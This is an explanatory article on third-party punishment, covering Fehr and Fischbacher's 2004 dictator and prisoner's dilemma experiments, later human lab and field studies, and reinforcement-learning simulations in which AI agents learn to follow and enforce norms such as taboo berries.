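# Third-party punishment: Fehr and Fischbacher's game and norm enforcement among AI agents

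## Fehr and Fischbacher's laboratory experiments

In third-party punishment, someone who was not harmed by a wrong punishes the wrongdoer. For example, a trader might refuse to deal with a merchant because the merchant cheated somebody else. Anthropologists and economic historians had long described such behaviour in the field before Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher turned it into a simple laboratory game in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004). Two people play for money while a third watches, and the third can give up some of their own money to take money away from a player. AI researchers, including Gillian Hadfield and her collaborators, later used third-party punishment to model how groups of artificial agents might learn and enforce norms. Whether the observer is a person or a machine, it gives something up to punish and gets nothing obvious in return, so it needs some other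 reason to do it.

A social norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group enforce on one another through approval and disapproval. They enforce it with sanctions, here meaning any acts that make a violator worse off, from a fine to a refusal to cooperate. Punishment is second-party when it comes from the person the violation harmed, and third-party when it comes from an observer whose own payoff the violation did not affect.

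Norms would cover little if only victims enforced them, because many violations have no particular victim. Fehr and Fischbacher give two examples. Someone who doesn't vote hurts nobody directly, and one shirker in a large work team does very little harm to each colleague. They also cite a 2001 theoretical result by Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak. When people meet repeatedly in pairs, strategies in which only victims punish are not evolutionarily stable (other strategies can displace them), while strategies that include third-party sanctions are.

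Punishment by bystanders is also informative about what a group regards as wrong, because bystanders have no loss of their own to resent, as a victim who hits back might. Outside the laboratory, however, a bystander may punish to build a reputation, and field studies can rarely separate that motive from others.

### The dictator experiment

The first experiment adds a third party to the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. Sixty-six students from two Zurich universities took part, in 22 groups of three. Player A, the dictator, started with 100 points and could pass 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of them to player B, who started with none and made no decisions. Player C, the third party, had 50 points and could spend them to punish A. A lost three points for every point C spent. Each point was worth 0.30 Swiss francs.

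The instructions used the term "deduction points" and avoided words like "punish". Because the players were anonymous to one another and played once, C could not earn a reputation, collect a favour later or benefit from better behaviour by A in future, so a selfish C would never spend anything. Fehr and Fischbacher therefore count any spending as evidence of strong reciprocity, a willingness to reward norm followers and punish violators at a net cost to oneself. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, contrast it with weak reciprocity, in which a person recovers the cost through repeated dealings.

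C also had to decide before learning what A had done. In this procedure, called the strategy method, subjects state in advance how they would respond to every possible action, and only the response to the action actually taken takes effect. Each C wrote down six numbers, one for each possible transfer. The method yields data even on transfers that dictators hardly ever choose.

Roughly 60% of third parties punished A at each transfer level below 50. The average amount rose as A gave less, from close to zero for an equal split to 14 points when A gave nothing. Recipients, who had to guess how C would respond, expected slightly more punishment than C imposed, but the difference was not statistically significant.

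Punishment was not enough to make sharing more profitable than keeping everything. A dictator who gave nothing lost an average of 3 × 14 = 42 points and kept 58, eight more than one who split equally and kept 50. Because each point the third party spends removes three from the dictator, punishment deters selfishness only if the third party spends more than a third of a point for every point the dictator withholds. The fitted rate was 0.28, so a dictator who withheld ten more points lost 8.4 of them to punishment.

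The average also doesn't show how unevenly the spending was spread among third parties. If about 60% of them account for all of it, those who punished a dictator for giving nothing gave up around 23 of their 50 points, and the rest gave up none. A dictator who gave nothing then had slightly less than a 50% chance of keeping all 100 points, and otherwise ended up with about 30. Dictators gave 24.5 points on average, not much more than the roughly one-fifth of the sum that dictators typically give when nobody can punish them. This comparison is across different studies, so it only hints that one potential punisher had little effect on giving.

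### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

Fehr and Fischbacher also tested a norm of cooperation by adding a third party to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A and B held ten points each and could either keep them or send all ten to the other player, in which case the experimenter tripled them. If both cooperated, each ended up with 30 points, and if both defected, each kept ten. If only one defected, the defector ended up with 40 and the other player with nothing. C then received 40 points, and A and B received another 15 each. C could punish either player, and as before, each point C gave up took three from the player punished. The 24 third parties again made their decisions by the strategy method.

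Of the 24 third parties, 45.8% punished a player who defected on a cooperator, and the average spent on punishment across all 24 was 3.35 points. When both players had defected, 20.8% punished and the average fell to 0.58. Hardly anyone punished a cooperator. Defection thus drew almost six times as much punishment when the partner had cooperated, which suggests that the third parties were applying a conditional norm that players should cooperate if their partner does. A player who defected on a cooperator gained ten points and lost about ten to punishment, so they roughly broke even. When both defected, the penalty was under two points, too small to deter anyone.

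### Victims against bystanders

Two further experiments compared punishment by third parties with punishment by victims. In the first, 92 subjects played the dictator game in pairs, and each player B received 50 points to punish with. B could punish their own dictator in one condition and only a dictator from another pair in the other. The experimenters arranged the pairs so that no two Bs could trade punishment of each other's dictators. Subjects went through both conditions, but those who had already punished as victims later punished less as third parties, so the statistical comparison uses only each subject's first condition.

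Victims spent 0.454 points on punishment for every point by which the transfer fell short of half, while third parties spent 0.207. Dictators broke even on withholding when the punisher spent one third of a point per point withheld. A dictator who withheld ten points from a recipient able to punish lost 13.6 points to punishment, and did best by sharing equally. When a third party did the punishing, the dictator lost 6.2 points, and the most profitable transfer was ten points out of 100. Part of the gap arose because 39% of third parties never punished at any transfer, compared with 26% of victims.

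The prisoner's dilemma gave the same ordering with 94 other subjects. Victims and partners in the game spent 8.40 points on a defector. Third parties spent 3.09 if the defector's partner had cooperated and 1.43 if the partner had defected too. Since defection gains ten points whatever the partner does, the arithmetic is short:

| Who can punish | Points spent on a defector | Defector's loss | Gain from defecting |
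|---|---|---|---|
| The other player | 8.40 | 25.2 | 10 |
| One third party, partner cooperated | 3.09 | 9.3 | 10 |
| One third party, partner defected | 1.43 | 4.3 | 10 |

The margin in the middle row is small, but it widens because third parties sometimes punished cooperators too. Players who defected on a cooperator finished with an average of 30.7 points, compared with 28.3 for those who cooperated.

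Third parties who had cooperated in their own game spent 3.65 points punishing someone who defected on a cooperator, while those who had defected spent 1.93. The groups were small and the difference was only marginally significant, but it fits the idea that people pay to enforce standards they keep themselves.

Fehr and Fischbacher infer that enforcing a norm takes more than one third party, and add that several are probably present quite often in real life. In the dictator game, two would be enough if each spent as much as a lone observer does, since twice 0.207 is 0.414, which is above the required third. But no experiment in the series had two observers, and with others present, each might leave the punishment to someone else.

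### What makes the third party pay

By 2004 economists had several formal theories of social preferences, meaning that people care about others' payoffs as well as their own. The experiments rule out some of these theories as explanations of third-party punishment. Pure altruism cannot explain it, because an altruist would not pay to make someone poorer. Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory of reciprocity, in which people return the kindness or hostility that others show them, cannot explain it either, because the dictator did nothing kind or unkind to C.

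The model in Bolton and Ockenfels's *ERC* (2000) also fails to explain the punishment. It assumes that people care about their own money and their share of the group's total, and that in a group of n they prefer a share of 1/n. In the dictator experiment, C held 50 of 150 points, exactly a third, whatever A gave to B. The model predicts that C would not punish at all, because punishing would cost C money and move the share away from a third, to 49/146 after the first point spent. The prediction would be the same if C started with 30 points. C would then hold less than a fair share, 30/130, but spending one point would lower it further, to 29/126.

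Fehr and Schmidt's survey reports similar evidence from an experiment by Gary Charness and Rabin. A player chose between 575 points for each of three people and a split that gave the chooser 600 and the others 900 and 300. The chooser received a third of the total either way, so a player who cared only about their own points and share would have taken the extra 25 points, but 54% chose the equal split.

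A model that does allow for third-party punishment is the one that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. Its players dislike inequality between themselves and each other player, taken one at a time. With payoffs x₁, …, xₙ, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over all the other players j. The parameter α measures how much i minds being behind and β how much i minds being ahead, with β no larger than α and between 0 and 1.

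Suppose the dictator gives nothing and C spends p points. C now has 50 − p, A has 100 − 3p and B has 0. C trails A by 50 − 2p and leads B by 50 − p, and with three players each gap counts half:

U_C = (50 − p) − (α/2)(50 − 2p) − (β/2)(50 − p).

Each additional point C spends on punishing A changes C's utility by −1 + α + β/2. So C punishes if α + β/2 > 1, and stops at p = 25, when A and C have equal payoffs.

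The pattern fits the data fairly well. The condition for punishing is the same for every transfer below 50, which would explain why the proportion of punishers stayed near 60%. Punishers are predicted to spend half a point less for each additional point transferred. If 60% of third parties punish, average spending should fall by 0.30 points per point transferred, close to the observed rate of 0.28. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector has 55 points and C has 40, so a punisher should spend 7.5 points to equalize their payoffs. The eleven who punished spent 7.31 on average, although the average could match the prediction even if individual spending varied widely.

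The number of punishers is harder to reconcile with the model. Fehr and Schmidt had estimated the spread of α from ultimatum games, in which a player can reject an offered share, leaving both players with nothing. They estimated that 40% of people have an α of 1 or more. The next 30% have an α of 0.5 and would punish only with a β above 1, which the model excludes. At most 40% should therefore punish, but 60% did. This is weak evidence against the model because there were so few third parties. If 13 of the 22 punished, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 77%.

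Two other results are harder to explain by an aversion to unequal payoffs. After mutual defection, A and B had 25 points each and C had 40. Punishing would only have widened C's lead, yet a fifth of the third parties punished. In the comparison experiment, third parties had received a transfer from a dictator of their own. A generous transfer brought their payoffs closer to that of the dictator they could punish, so it should have made them punish less, but it made no significant difference.

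David Levine's 1998 model accounts for both. C gives A's payoff a weight of (a_C + λa_A)/(1 + λ), where a_C and a_A measure how altruistic or spiteful each of them is and λ measures how much C's attitude depends on A's character. C punishes when the weight drops below −1/3, because each point C spends takes three from A. A stingy transfer or a defection shows that A is selfish, regardless of what C has earned elsewhere. But it shows this equally to the victim, so the model implies that victims and bystanders punish alike. In the dictator game, victims punished at more than double the rate of bystanders. Inequality aversion correctly predicts that victims punish more, since each point a dictator withholds widens the gap to the recipient by two points and the gap to a bystander by one.

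The two models give the punisher different reasons for paying. In Levine's model, the third party dislikes selfish people. In Fehr and Schmidt's, the third party wants to reduce the gap between themselves and someone richer, and does not care as such about the inequality between dictator and recipient. Neither is obviously upholding a norm. A theory by Armin Falk and Fischbacher comes closer to that, because inequality provokes its punishers but they do not aim to remove it. However, it too fails to account for the results when both players defected. Questionnaires filled in after the prisoner's dilemma suggested that anger was the immediate cause of punishment, since the emotions that subjects reported for hypothetical defections followed the pattern of actual punishment. Fehr and Fischbacher note that this does not prove that anger drove the decisions.

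The design limits what can be concluded from the figures, apart from later doubts about whether the result holds in other settings. The two experiments with a pure observer had 46 third parties in total, all students in one city. In the dictator game, five of each third party's six decisions never took effect, and people considering a possible insult to a stranger may be calmer than people who have just watched it happen. Fehr and Fischbacher acknowledge this concern and cite two studies in which this procedure, called the strategy method, did not change behaviour. Experimenters use one-shot anonymous play because it excludes reputation and future gain as motives, but Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, caution that it may also remove important aspects of social relations. Among neighbours or colleagues, a punisher may face retaliation or win respect, and either would change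 the incentive to punish.

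## Later experiments and field studies with people

Fehr and Fischbacher's pure observers were a few dozen students in one city. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Henrich, McElreath and colleagues ran a simpler version of the dictator game with a much wider range of people, as part of a study of 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents. Their subjects included foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya, farmers in Bolivia and, for comparison, Americans. The dictator divided a sum worth one day's local wage, and the third party received half that amount. Using the strategy method, the third party decided whether to pay 10% of the stake to take 30% of it from the dictator.

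Two-thirds of third parties paid to punish a dictator who gave nothing. The proportion ranged from about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania to over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. In every population, fewer people punished as offers rose towards an equal split. Henrich and colleagues also worked out each third party's threshold, the lowest offer they would leave unpunished. Population alone explained 38% of the variation in thresholds, while age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth together explained 11%.

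Populations that punished more also gave more in a separate dictator game with no punisher. Average gifts were 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points higher for each additional ten points in a population's average threshold, depending on the statistical controls. Henrich and colleagues consider this consistent with theories in which altruism and costly punishment evolve together. But the comparison covers only 14 populations, and the same correlation would appear if generous communities took more offence at stinginess. Fear of punishment alone would not have produced equal splits anywhere, because a dictator who gave nothing and lost 30% of the stake still kept 70%.

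Later comparisons also point to national differences. Ye and Wang (2025), in *Cultural Individualism–Collectivism and Third‐Party Punishment and Compensation*, gave people realistic court cases and found Chinese participants more willing than Americans to punish offenders and compensate victims. In a 2025 working paper, Kamei, Sharma and Walker studied third parties who could punish one another. In the United Kingdom, third parties strongly punished peers who let defectors off, which encouraged third parties to punish defectors by giving them a selfish reason to pay for it. In India, third parties punished less overall, and changes in group size and incentives had no discernible effect.

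### Who is watching

People who are anonymous to the other players may still want to look good to the experimenter. *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, 2007) therefore varied who would find out what a third party had done. In the main experiment, 87 students at the University of Pennsylvania each received $10 and saw the record of a real prisoner's dilemma in which one player had cooperated and the other had then defected. Each dollar they spent on punishment took three from the defector. Some students dropped their payment into a bin in a sealed envelope, so that nobody could trace it to them. Others had to count out the money in front of an experimenter, and a third group knew they would have to stand up and announce the amount to everyone in the session.

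| Who would learn of the decision | Third parties who punished | Average spent | Defector's loss | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42% | $1.06 | $3.18 | $5 |
| An experimenter | 65% | $2.54 | $7.62 | $5 |
| Experimenters and other participants | 67% | $3.17 | $9.51 | $5 |

Only third parties with an audience punished enough to make defection unprofitable. One experimenter was a sufficient audience, and adding a roomful of students made no significant further difference. At least one student who had to announce the outcome lied about it. An earlier experiment with 43 third parties and a different game had results in the same direction, though its main statistical test fell just short of significance. Kurzban and colleagues infer that people's taste for punishing on a stranger's behalf is weak compared with their taste for money, and that concern for reputation helped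 to shape this taste for punishing.

Defenders of strong reciprocity can point to the top row of the table: when nobody could find out, 42% of third parties still paid to punish, and average spending was 10.6% of what they had. In the 2004 prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding figures were 46% and 8.4%. An audience raises punishment a good deal, but even without one, people punish about as much as they did in the original experiment.

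Third parties might also punish to teach the wrongdoer a lesson. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014) tests this with a game in which one player entrusts money to another, who may return too little of it. Third parties were more likely to punish unfair returns than fair ones even when the target would never know about the punishment, although the difference in how much they spent on it narrowly missed statistical significance. They punished more often and more heavily when the target would know. Their motive therefore seems to be partly retribution and partly deterrence.

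### Reacting to a real event

In *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013) make a more damaging criticism of the game itself. The standard third party can only punish or do nothing, so any mistake or wish to please the experimenter shows up as punishment. The strategy method may add to the problem, because subjects who must respond to a series of increasingly unfair offers may guess that the experimenter expects their answers to vary. They must also predict how angry they would feel, and people often predict their emotions badly.

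Pedersen and colleagues changed all of this at once. Their 315 students at the University of Miami believed they were playing with two other people over a network, but a computer program controlled both. Each player had $5. One of the program's players, the dictator, took either $4 or nothing from a recipient, and the student was either that recipient or a witness. In the next round the student received another $5 and could give some of it to the dictator, do nothing, or destroy some of the dictator's money at a cost of 25 cents per dollar. The remaining player could not see the result.

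Of the 65 students who witnessed the unfair taking, 11 paid to punish it. Only two destroyed $4 or more, the amount needed to cancel the dictator's gain, compared with 13 of the 61 victims. Witnesses of unfairness were more envious than witnesses of fair play, but they were no angrier after adjusting for envy.

Other subjects only imagined the same situation. In an online sample, 16% of them said they would destroy at least $4, while 3% of real witnesses did. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that errors in predicting one's own feelings could have inflated the earlier results. The gap in punishment is much smaller for Miami students, who are the closer comparison, since 6% of those who imagined the situation said they would destroy that much. But in both samples, people who imagined the situation predicted more anger than real witnesses reported.

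So many features of the game changed at once that the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment* (Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand, 2015) varied two of them separately, with 323 online third parties. A dictator with 50 cents gave either half or nothing. The third party had 25 or 50 cents and could spend up to ten cents on punishment at the usual rate, with each cent taking three from the dictator. Third parties either used the strategy method or responded to a choice the dictator had already made.

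Third parties spent an average of 2.08 cents to punish selfish dictators and 0.21 cents to punish fair ones. Those who responded to an actual choice spent 0.15 cents less to punish selfish dictators than those who used the strategy method, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 cents less to 0.8 cents more. The strategy method could therefore have inflated punishment substantially in this experiment, but it could not account for all of the punishment.

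Envy did not explain the punishment well. Third parties with 25 cents ended up poorer than a selfish dictator and reported more envy than those with 50 cents, but they did not punish significantly more. Angrier third parties spent more on punishment, about 0.8 cents for each point on a seven-point anger scale. A second experiment with 153 third parties found no sign that the poorer ones had held back because they had less to spend.

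These results also count against Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, in which third parties punish to narrow the gap between themselves and someone richer. A third party with 50 cents already had as much as a selfish dictator, so the model predicts no punishment, but these third parties punished too.

The stakes were tiny, and the analysis excluded the 39% of subjects who failed a comprehension test. Even so, the strategy method and envy now look like poor explanations for why Pedersen and colleagues saw so little punishment. Their subjects could also reward the dictator, and no other player was watching them. Either difference may have mattered more.

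### Punishing to earn trust

If people punish more in front of an audience, they may be getting something back. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) propose that punishers gain trust. Researchers have since simulated the study with language models. In the paper's model, some people do best by cooperating when others trust them, and some do best by exploiting that trust. Observers want to team up with the trustworthy people but cannot tell the two types apart. Punishing sometimes requires a large sacrifice and sometimes a small one. The sacrifice is small more often for trustworthy people, who for instance stand to gain more from a grateful victim.

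Let b be the probability that a stranger is trustworthy times the benefit of accepting such a partner, and c the probability that the stranger is exploitative times the harm. In one case that Jordan and colleagues simulate, c is twice b, so an observer who accepted everyone would lose on average. Punishing would bring only a small loss to 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative ones, and people punish only when their loss would be small. Accepting punishers then yields 0.4b − 0.1c = 0.2b per stranger met, while accepting non-punishers yields 0.6b − 0.9c = −1.2b. The observer should therefore accept only punishers, who make up their losses by gaining partners. In general, punishment works as a signal of trustworthiness if trustworthy people are more than c/b times as likely as exploitative people to face a small loss from punishing, and exploitative people are more than b/c times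 as likely as trustworthy people to face a large one.

Jordan and colleagues tested whether punishing selfishness is an honest signal of trustworthiness, using 397 pairs of online participants. One member of each pair could pay to punish a stranger's selfishness. The other then chose how much money to entrust to the first, the experimenters tripled it, and the first chose how much to return. Participants entrusted 16 percentage points more of their money to punishers than to non-punishers, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy, returning 8 points more.

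Helping someone directly was a better sign of trustworthiness than punishing. In another 393 pairs, the first member had chances both to help and to punish. The proportion who punished fell from 41% to 30%, and punishing increased trust by only 4 points. Once the analysis took helping into account, punishers were no more trustworthy than people who did not punish.

The drop supports the signalling theory, but the 30% who still punished are harder for it to explain, since they were paying to gain very little trust. Strong reciprocity easily explains them as people who want to see selfishness punished. The two accounts are compatible if past reputational rewards gave people that desire. As both accounts would predict, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, found that people who punished both on their own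 behalf and as third parties also behaved generously in games with no strategic element.

Later studies suggest that punishment is an ambiguous signal. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022) reports that people spent more on both punishing and helping when someone was observing them, but the increase was greater for helping, and the preference for helpful partners was stronger than the preference for punitive ones. In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) found that acting without first checking the personal cost was a sign of trustworthiness in helpers but not in punishers. However, *Why we don't always punish* (2019) reports that people choosing a partner prefer third parties who punish to victims who punish.

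### Paid punishers and pooled results

Paying third parties to punish can reduce cooperation, even though it would let a group avoid relying on anger or reputation. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports experiments with 3,099 dictators in the pooled data. Dictators shared less when the third party profited from punishing, even before they had experienced any punishment. Only a rule that restricted punishment to unfair offers prevented the decline. Recipients still tended to choose games with paid punishers, which reduced their expected earnings by nearly 20%. Most participants reasoned that payment would increase punishment and that more punishment would increase cooperation. The cost to punishers makes third-party punishment puzzling, but it may also help make it credible, because a punisher who profits may have reason to fine fair dictators too.

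The broadest recent evidence on whether intervention works is *The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior* (Shen, Cai and Wu, 2025), which pooled 130 effects from 40 studies with 10,289 participants. It found that third-party intervention increased prosocial behaviour by a medium-to-large amount. Stronger and more probable interventions had larger effects, much as deterrence calculations for the 2004 games would suggest. The cost of intervening made no significant difference. The search covered rewards, compensation and gossip as well as fines, so the average does not estimate the effect of costly punishment alone.

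The largest and newest evidence shows that third parties can change how others behave, but their motives for punishing are much less settled. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of belief in a just world on third-party punishment*, analysed 46 papers with 15,772 participants to see whether people who believe that everyone gets what they deserve are more inclined to punish. The correlation was 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. This general belief therefore does little to predict who will punish, although anger at a particular act may still matter. *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) favours a moral motive over strategic self-interest.

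### Outside the laboratory

In a 2012 critique, the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people pay to punish in experiments but disputed that such punishment sustains cooperation in everyday life. He argued that the small societies anthropologists describe rely mostly on gossip, ridicule and ostracism, which involve little sacrifice by the individual, and that they often coordinate harsher sanctions so that nobody has to act alone. If he is right, laboratory games exaggerate the problem of who bears the burden of punishing, because they let a lone observer punish only by paying to fine the offender.

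In field experiments published in 2014 and 2016, Loukas Balafoutas, Nikos Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach had actors drop litter in front of strangers in public places to see whether the strangers would punish them. Some bystanders confronted the litterer. Others punished indirectly, by withholding help when the litterer needed it, and confrontation was less common when this option was available. Strangers did not reward the people who confronted litterers, which counts against the theory that a better reputation compensates people for punishing.

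In the 2016 experiment, bystanders were no more likely to punish a serious violation than a minor one, whereas in the laboratory punishment rises steadily with unfairness. Bystanders also worried more about retaliation when the violation was worse. Third parties in the standard game pay a fixed price to punish, and their target cannot retaliate, but on the street confronting someone may be riskier when the offence is worse.

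In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked how people learn which response their group expects. They showed 314 adults in Quebec descriptions of everyday violations, such as swearing at a children's daycare centre. On average, participants said they would do nothing in 73% of cases, gossip about the offender in 12%, make a derogatory remark in 10% and avoid the person in future in 5%.

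Participants then guessed how other people would respond to 22 new violations, and saw a real person's answer after each guess. The experimenters had selected the answers so that 15 of the 22 favoured gossip in one group, avoidance in another and confrontation in the third. Afterwards, participants responded to the original violations again. In the gossip group, the estimated probability of choosing gossip in response to a typical violation rose from 2.6% to 6.0%, compared with rises of about one percentage point in the other groups. Avoidance rose from 1.2% to 2.7% in the avoidance group, and confrontation rose from 1.0% to 1.6% in the confrontation group, but each of these rises was significantly larger than the change in only one of the other two groups.

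The choices were hypothetical and cost nothing, and 293 of the 314 participants were women. No group watched people who mostly did nothing, so the general increase in punishment may partly reflect answering the same questions twice. Repetition could not explain why the increase depended on which punishment participants had seen. Participants also applied what they saw to different violations, which suggests that they learned something more general than how to respond to a particular act. Their ratings of how inappropriate the violations were did not change overall, but rose slightly for violations where they had switched from doing nothing to punishing.

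## Reinforcement-learning simulations of punishment and norms

Bystanders can enforce a norm together only if they agree on what it forbids. A cheating merchant loses far more when the whole market refuses to deal with him than when one trader does. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models a society with no central enforcer, in which collective punishment by ordinary people is enough to deter wrongdoing. AI researchers later built simulations based on this account.

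In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Hadfield and Weingast call such an arrangement a normative social order. Its members share a classification scheme that defines which actions are punishable, and they punish offenders, for instance by refusing to cooperate with them. The scheme may come from custom, or a recognised authority may announce it. They argue that medieval Iceland and gold-rush California kept legal order this way. For the order to last, people need both an incentive to punish and a way to coordinate their punishment.

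*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair, Hadfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that third-party punishment turns a problem of cooperation into one of coordination. If others will punish defection by more than the defector gains, each agent does best to cooperate, and the group only has to settle which acts everyone will punish. Self-interest alone does not settle this, because patient players in an indefinitely repeated game can sustain a vast range of behaviour by punishing departures from it. A public classification of acts picks out one pattern, and each member does best to follow it as long as the others do (game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium). The argument deals only with coordination. Sarkar and colleagues note that punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so agents also need some return from it, such as the removal of a competitor or a reward that the designer builds in.

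### Why a group might keep pointless rules

The simulations began with *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018). The paper distinguishes important rules, which directly benefit someone when others comply, from silly rules, which a group enforces although their content doesn't directly affect anyone's welfare. Its example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men keep their arrows warm in smoke, use only dark feathers, and make far more arrows than they need. On nine recorded trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The others mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers. An AI system that learned only the useful steps of arrow-making would break the Awá's norms.

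To see what such rules might be good for, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members. Each interaction involves a potential victim, a bystander and an outsider who may break a rule. Some members always punish violations when they are the bystander, and the rest never do. Punishers give up a small amount of payoff in every interaction to signal that they punish, and the outsider complies only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains one point from compliance and loses one from a violation. If a proportion θ of members are punishers, the victim can therefore expect θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1 points. Members can leave at any time for a payoff of zero, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members punish. They don't know θ, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet.

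Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses anything, but everyone still sees whether the bystander is a punisher. Silly rules thus let members risk nothing important while they check whether the group enforces its rules. If nine interactions in ten concern silly rules, a member observes ten bystanders for every important interaction.

When members were already confident that 60% of the group punished, this information was worth little and silly rules were a burden. At a signalling fee of 0.02, a punisher in a group with 90% silly rules loses 0.2 in fees for each important interaction but can expect a return of only 0.1, because the victim gains 0.2 on average and a member is the victim half the time. At this fee, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed.

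Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then made members less certain about the proportion of punishers. Members still expected 60% to be punishers, but seeing one non-punisher would lower their estimate to 40%, compared with 59% for a confident member. When the fee was low enough, about 75% of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When only 40% were actually punishers, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up faster than groups with few.

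The result depends on the assumption that anyone who enforces silly rules also enforces important ones. In a society that policed dress but tolerated fraud, watching people enforce the dress code would mislead an observer about whether they punish fraud. The model also fixes in advance who punishes, so it does not explain why anyone pays the fee.

### The berry game

The members of those groups updated their beliefs by a formula and punished automatically. Later work used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in a shared environment. A neural network turns what each agent observes into an action. The actions are random at first, and training gradually changes the network to favour actions that lead to more reward for that agent. Punishing in Fehr and Fischbacher's game only required writing down a number, but a learning agent must discover how to recognise an offender,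 get within range and take aim.

In January 2022 Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a study of agents that have to learn to follow and enforce norms. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, move around a two-dimensional world for 1,000 time steps, eating berries of 24 colours. A berry is worth four points, and there are enough for everyone. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to act. It then cuts the value of each later berry to one point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and cannot easily tell which one did the harm, a difficulty researchers call a credit-assignment problem.

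Agents can also fire a beam at one another. Firing costs the user 20 points and costs the target 35. The experiment has three conditions:

- With no rule, no berry is taboo and hitting another agent never pays.
- With the important rule, an agent that eats the poisonous berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, although it cannot see its own mark. Whoever hits a marked agent receives 35 points, and the mark disappears.
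- With the important rule and a silly rule, eating one particular harmless berry also marks an agent, with the same consequences.

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | 35 − 20 = +15 | 35 | −20 |
| Unmarked agent | −20 | 35 | −55 |

Punishment always lowers the group's total reward in the short run. The punisher gains on average only when the chance that the target is marked as an offender exceeds 20/35, or about 57%. Chasing offenders also takes time that the agent could have spent eating.

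Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a rule, but they did with either set of rules, because a punishment soon after eating is much easier to connect with the berry than a loss 100 steps later. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only after that ate fewer taboo berries. After this early learning, groups with rules earned more in total than groups without, even after subtracting the rewards they gave up to punish.

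Adding the silly rule helped further. With two taboo berries, agents had more offenders to practise punishing early in training, and they became better at it. They later avoided the poison more effectively, and even ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with only one taboo. Köster and colleagues' explanation is that chasing and hitting an offender works the same way for any rule, whereas complying requires learning what each rule forbids. Silly rules help here by giving agents practice, rather than by providing information about other members as in the 2018 model.

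The silly rule helped agents learn sooner, but it raised the group's earnings only temporarily. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with the rule to 15 without it, the difference in earnings was significant only in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. The difference in the sixth was no longer significant after a correction for making ten comparisons. An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), also found the group's gain only in the middle of training. That paper suggests that losses from enforcing a pointless rule, or from overcautious foraging, may have offset the continuing benefit of avoiding poison.

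In the 2020 preprint, some populations with only the important rule relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, while those that also had the silly rule did not. The silly rule tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify, either because the poison took longer to act or because there were more kinds of berry, but the pattern was uneven.

To test whether practice was the cause, Köster and colleagues compared populations. With only the important rule, populations that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). They also took agents out of the game at different stages and put each one in an empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish and more reluctant to eat the poison. Early punishment again predicted later avoidance, with a correlation of −0.86 under the important rule alone. With the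 silly rule added, both correlations were weaker and not statistically significant, perhaps because nearly all of those populations punished a lot.

### Learning what to punish

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) lets the agents develop their own classification scheme, rather than having the experimenters decide which berries are taboo. Whenever one agent has another within range, it either fires, which counts as disapproval, or doesn't, which counts as approval. Every agent uses a public record of these decisions to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at.

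For each decision, let z be 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it did not, and let q be the classifier's estimate of the probability of firing. Over M decisions, training reduces the error

L = −(1/M) Σ [z log q + (1 − z) log(1 − q)],

which is small when q is near 1 for behaviour that drew punishment and near 0 for behaviour that did not. The prediction then affects the agent's reward. An agent that fires receives an extra

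+g if q ≥ 0.5, or −h if q < 0.5,

and an agent that holds its fire receives nothing extra. It gains by punishing as the group does and loses by punishing anyone else, but pays no penalty for letting an offence pass.

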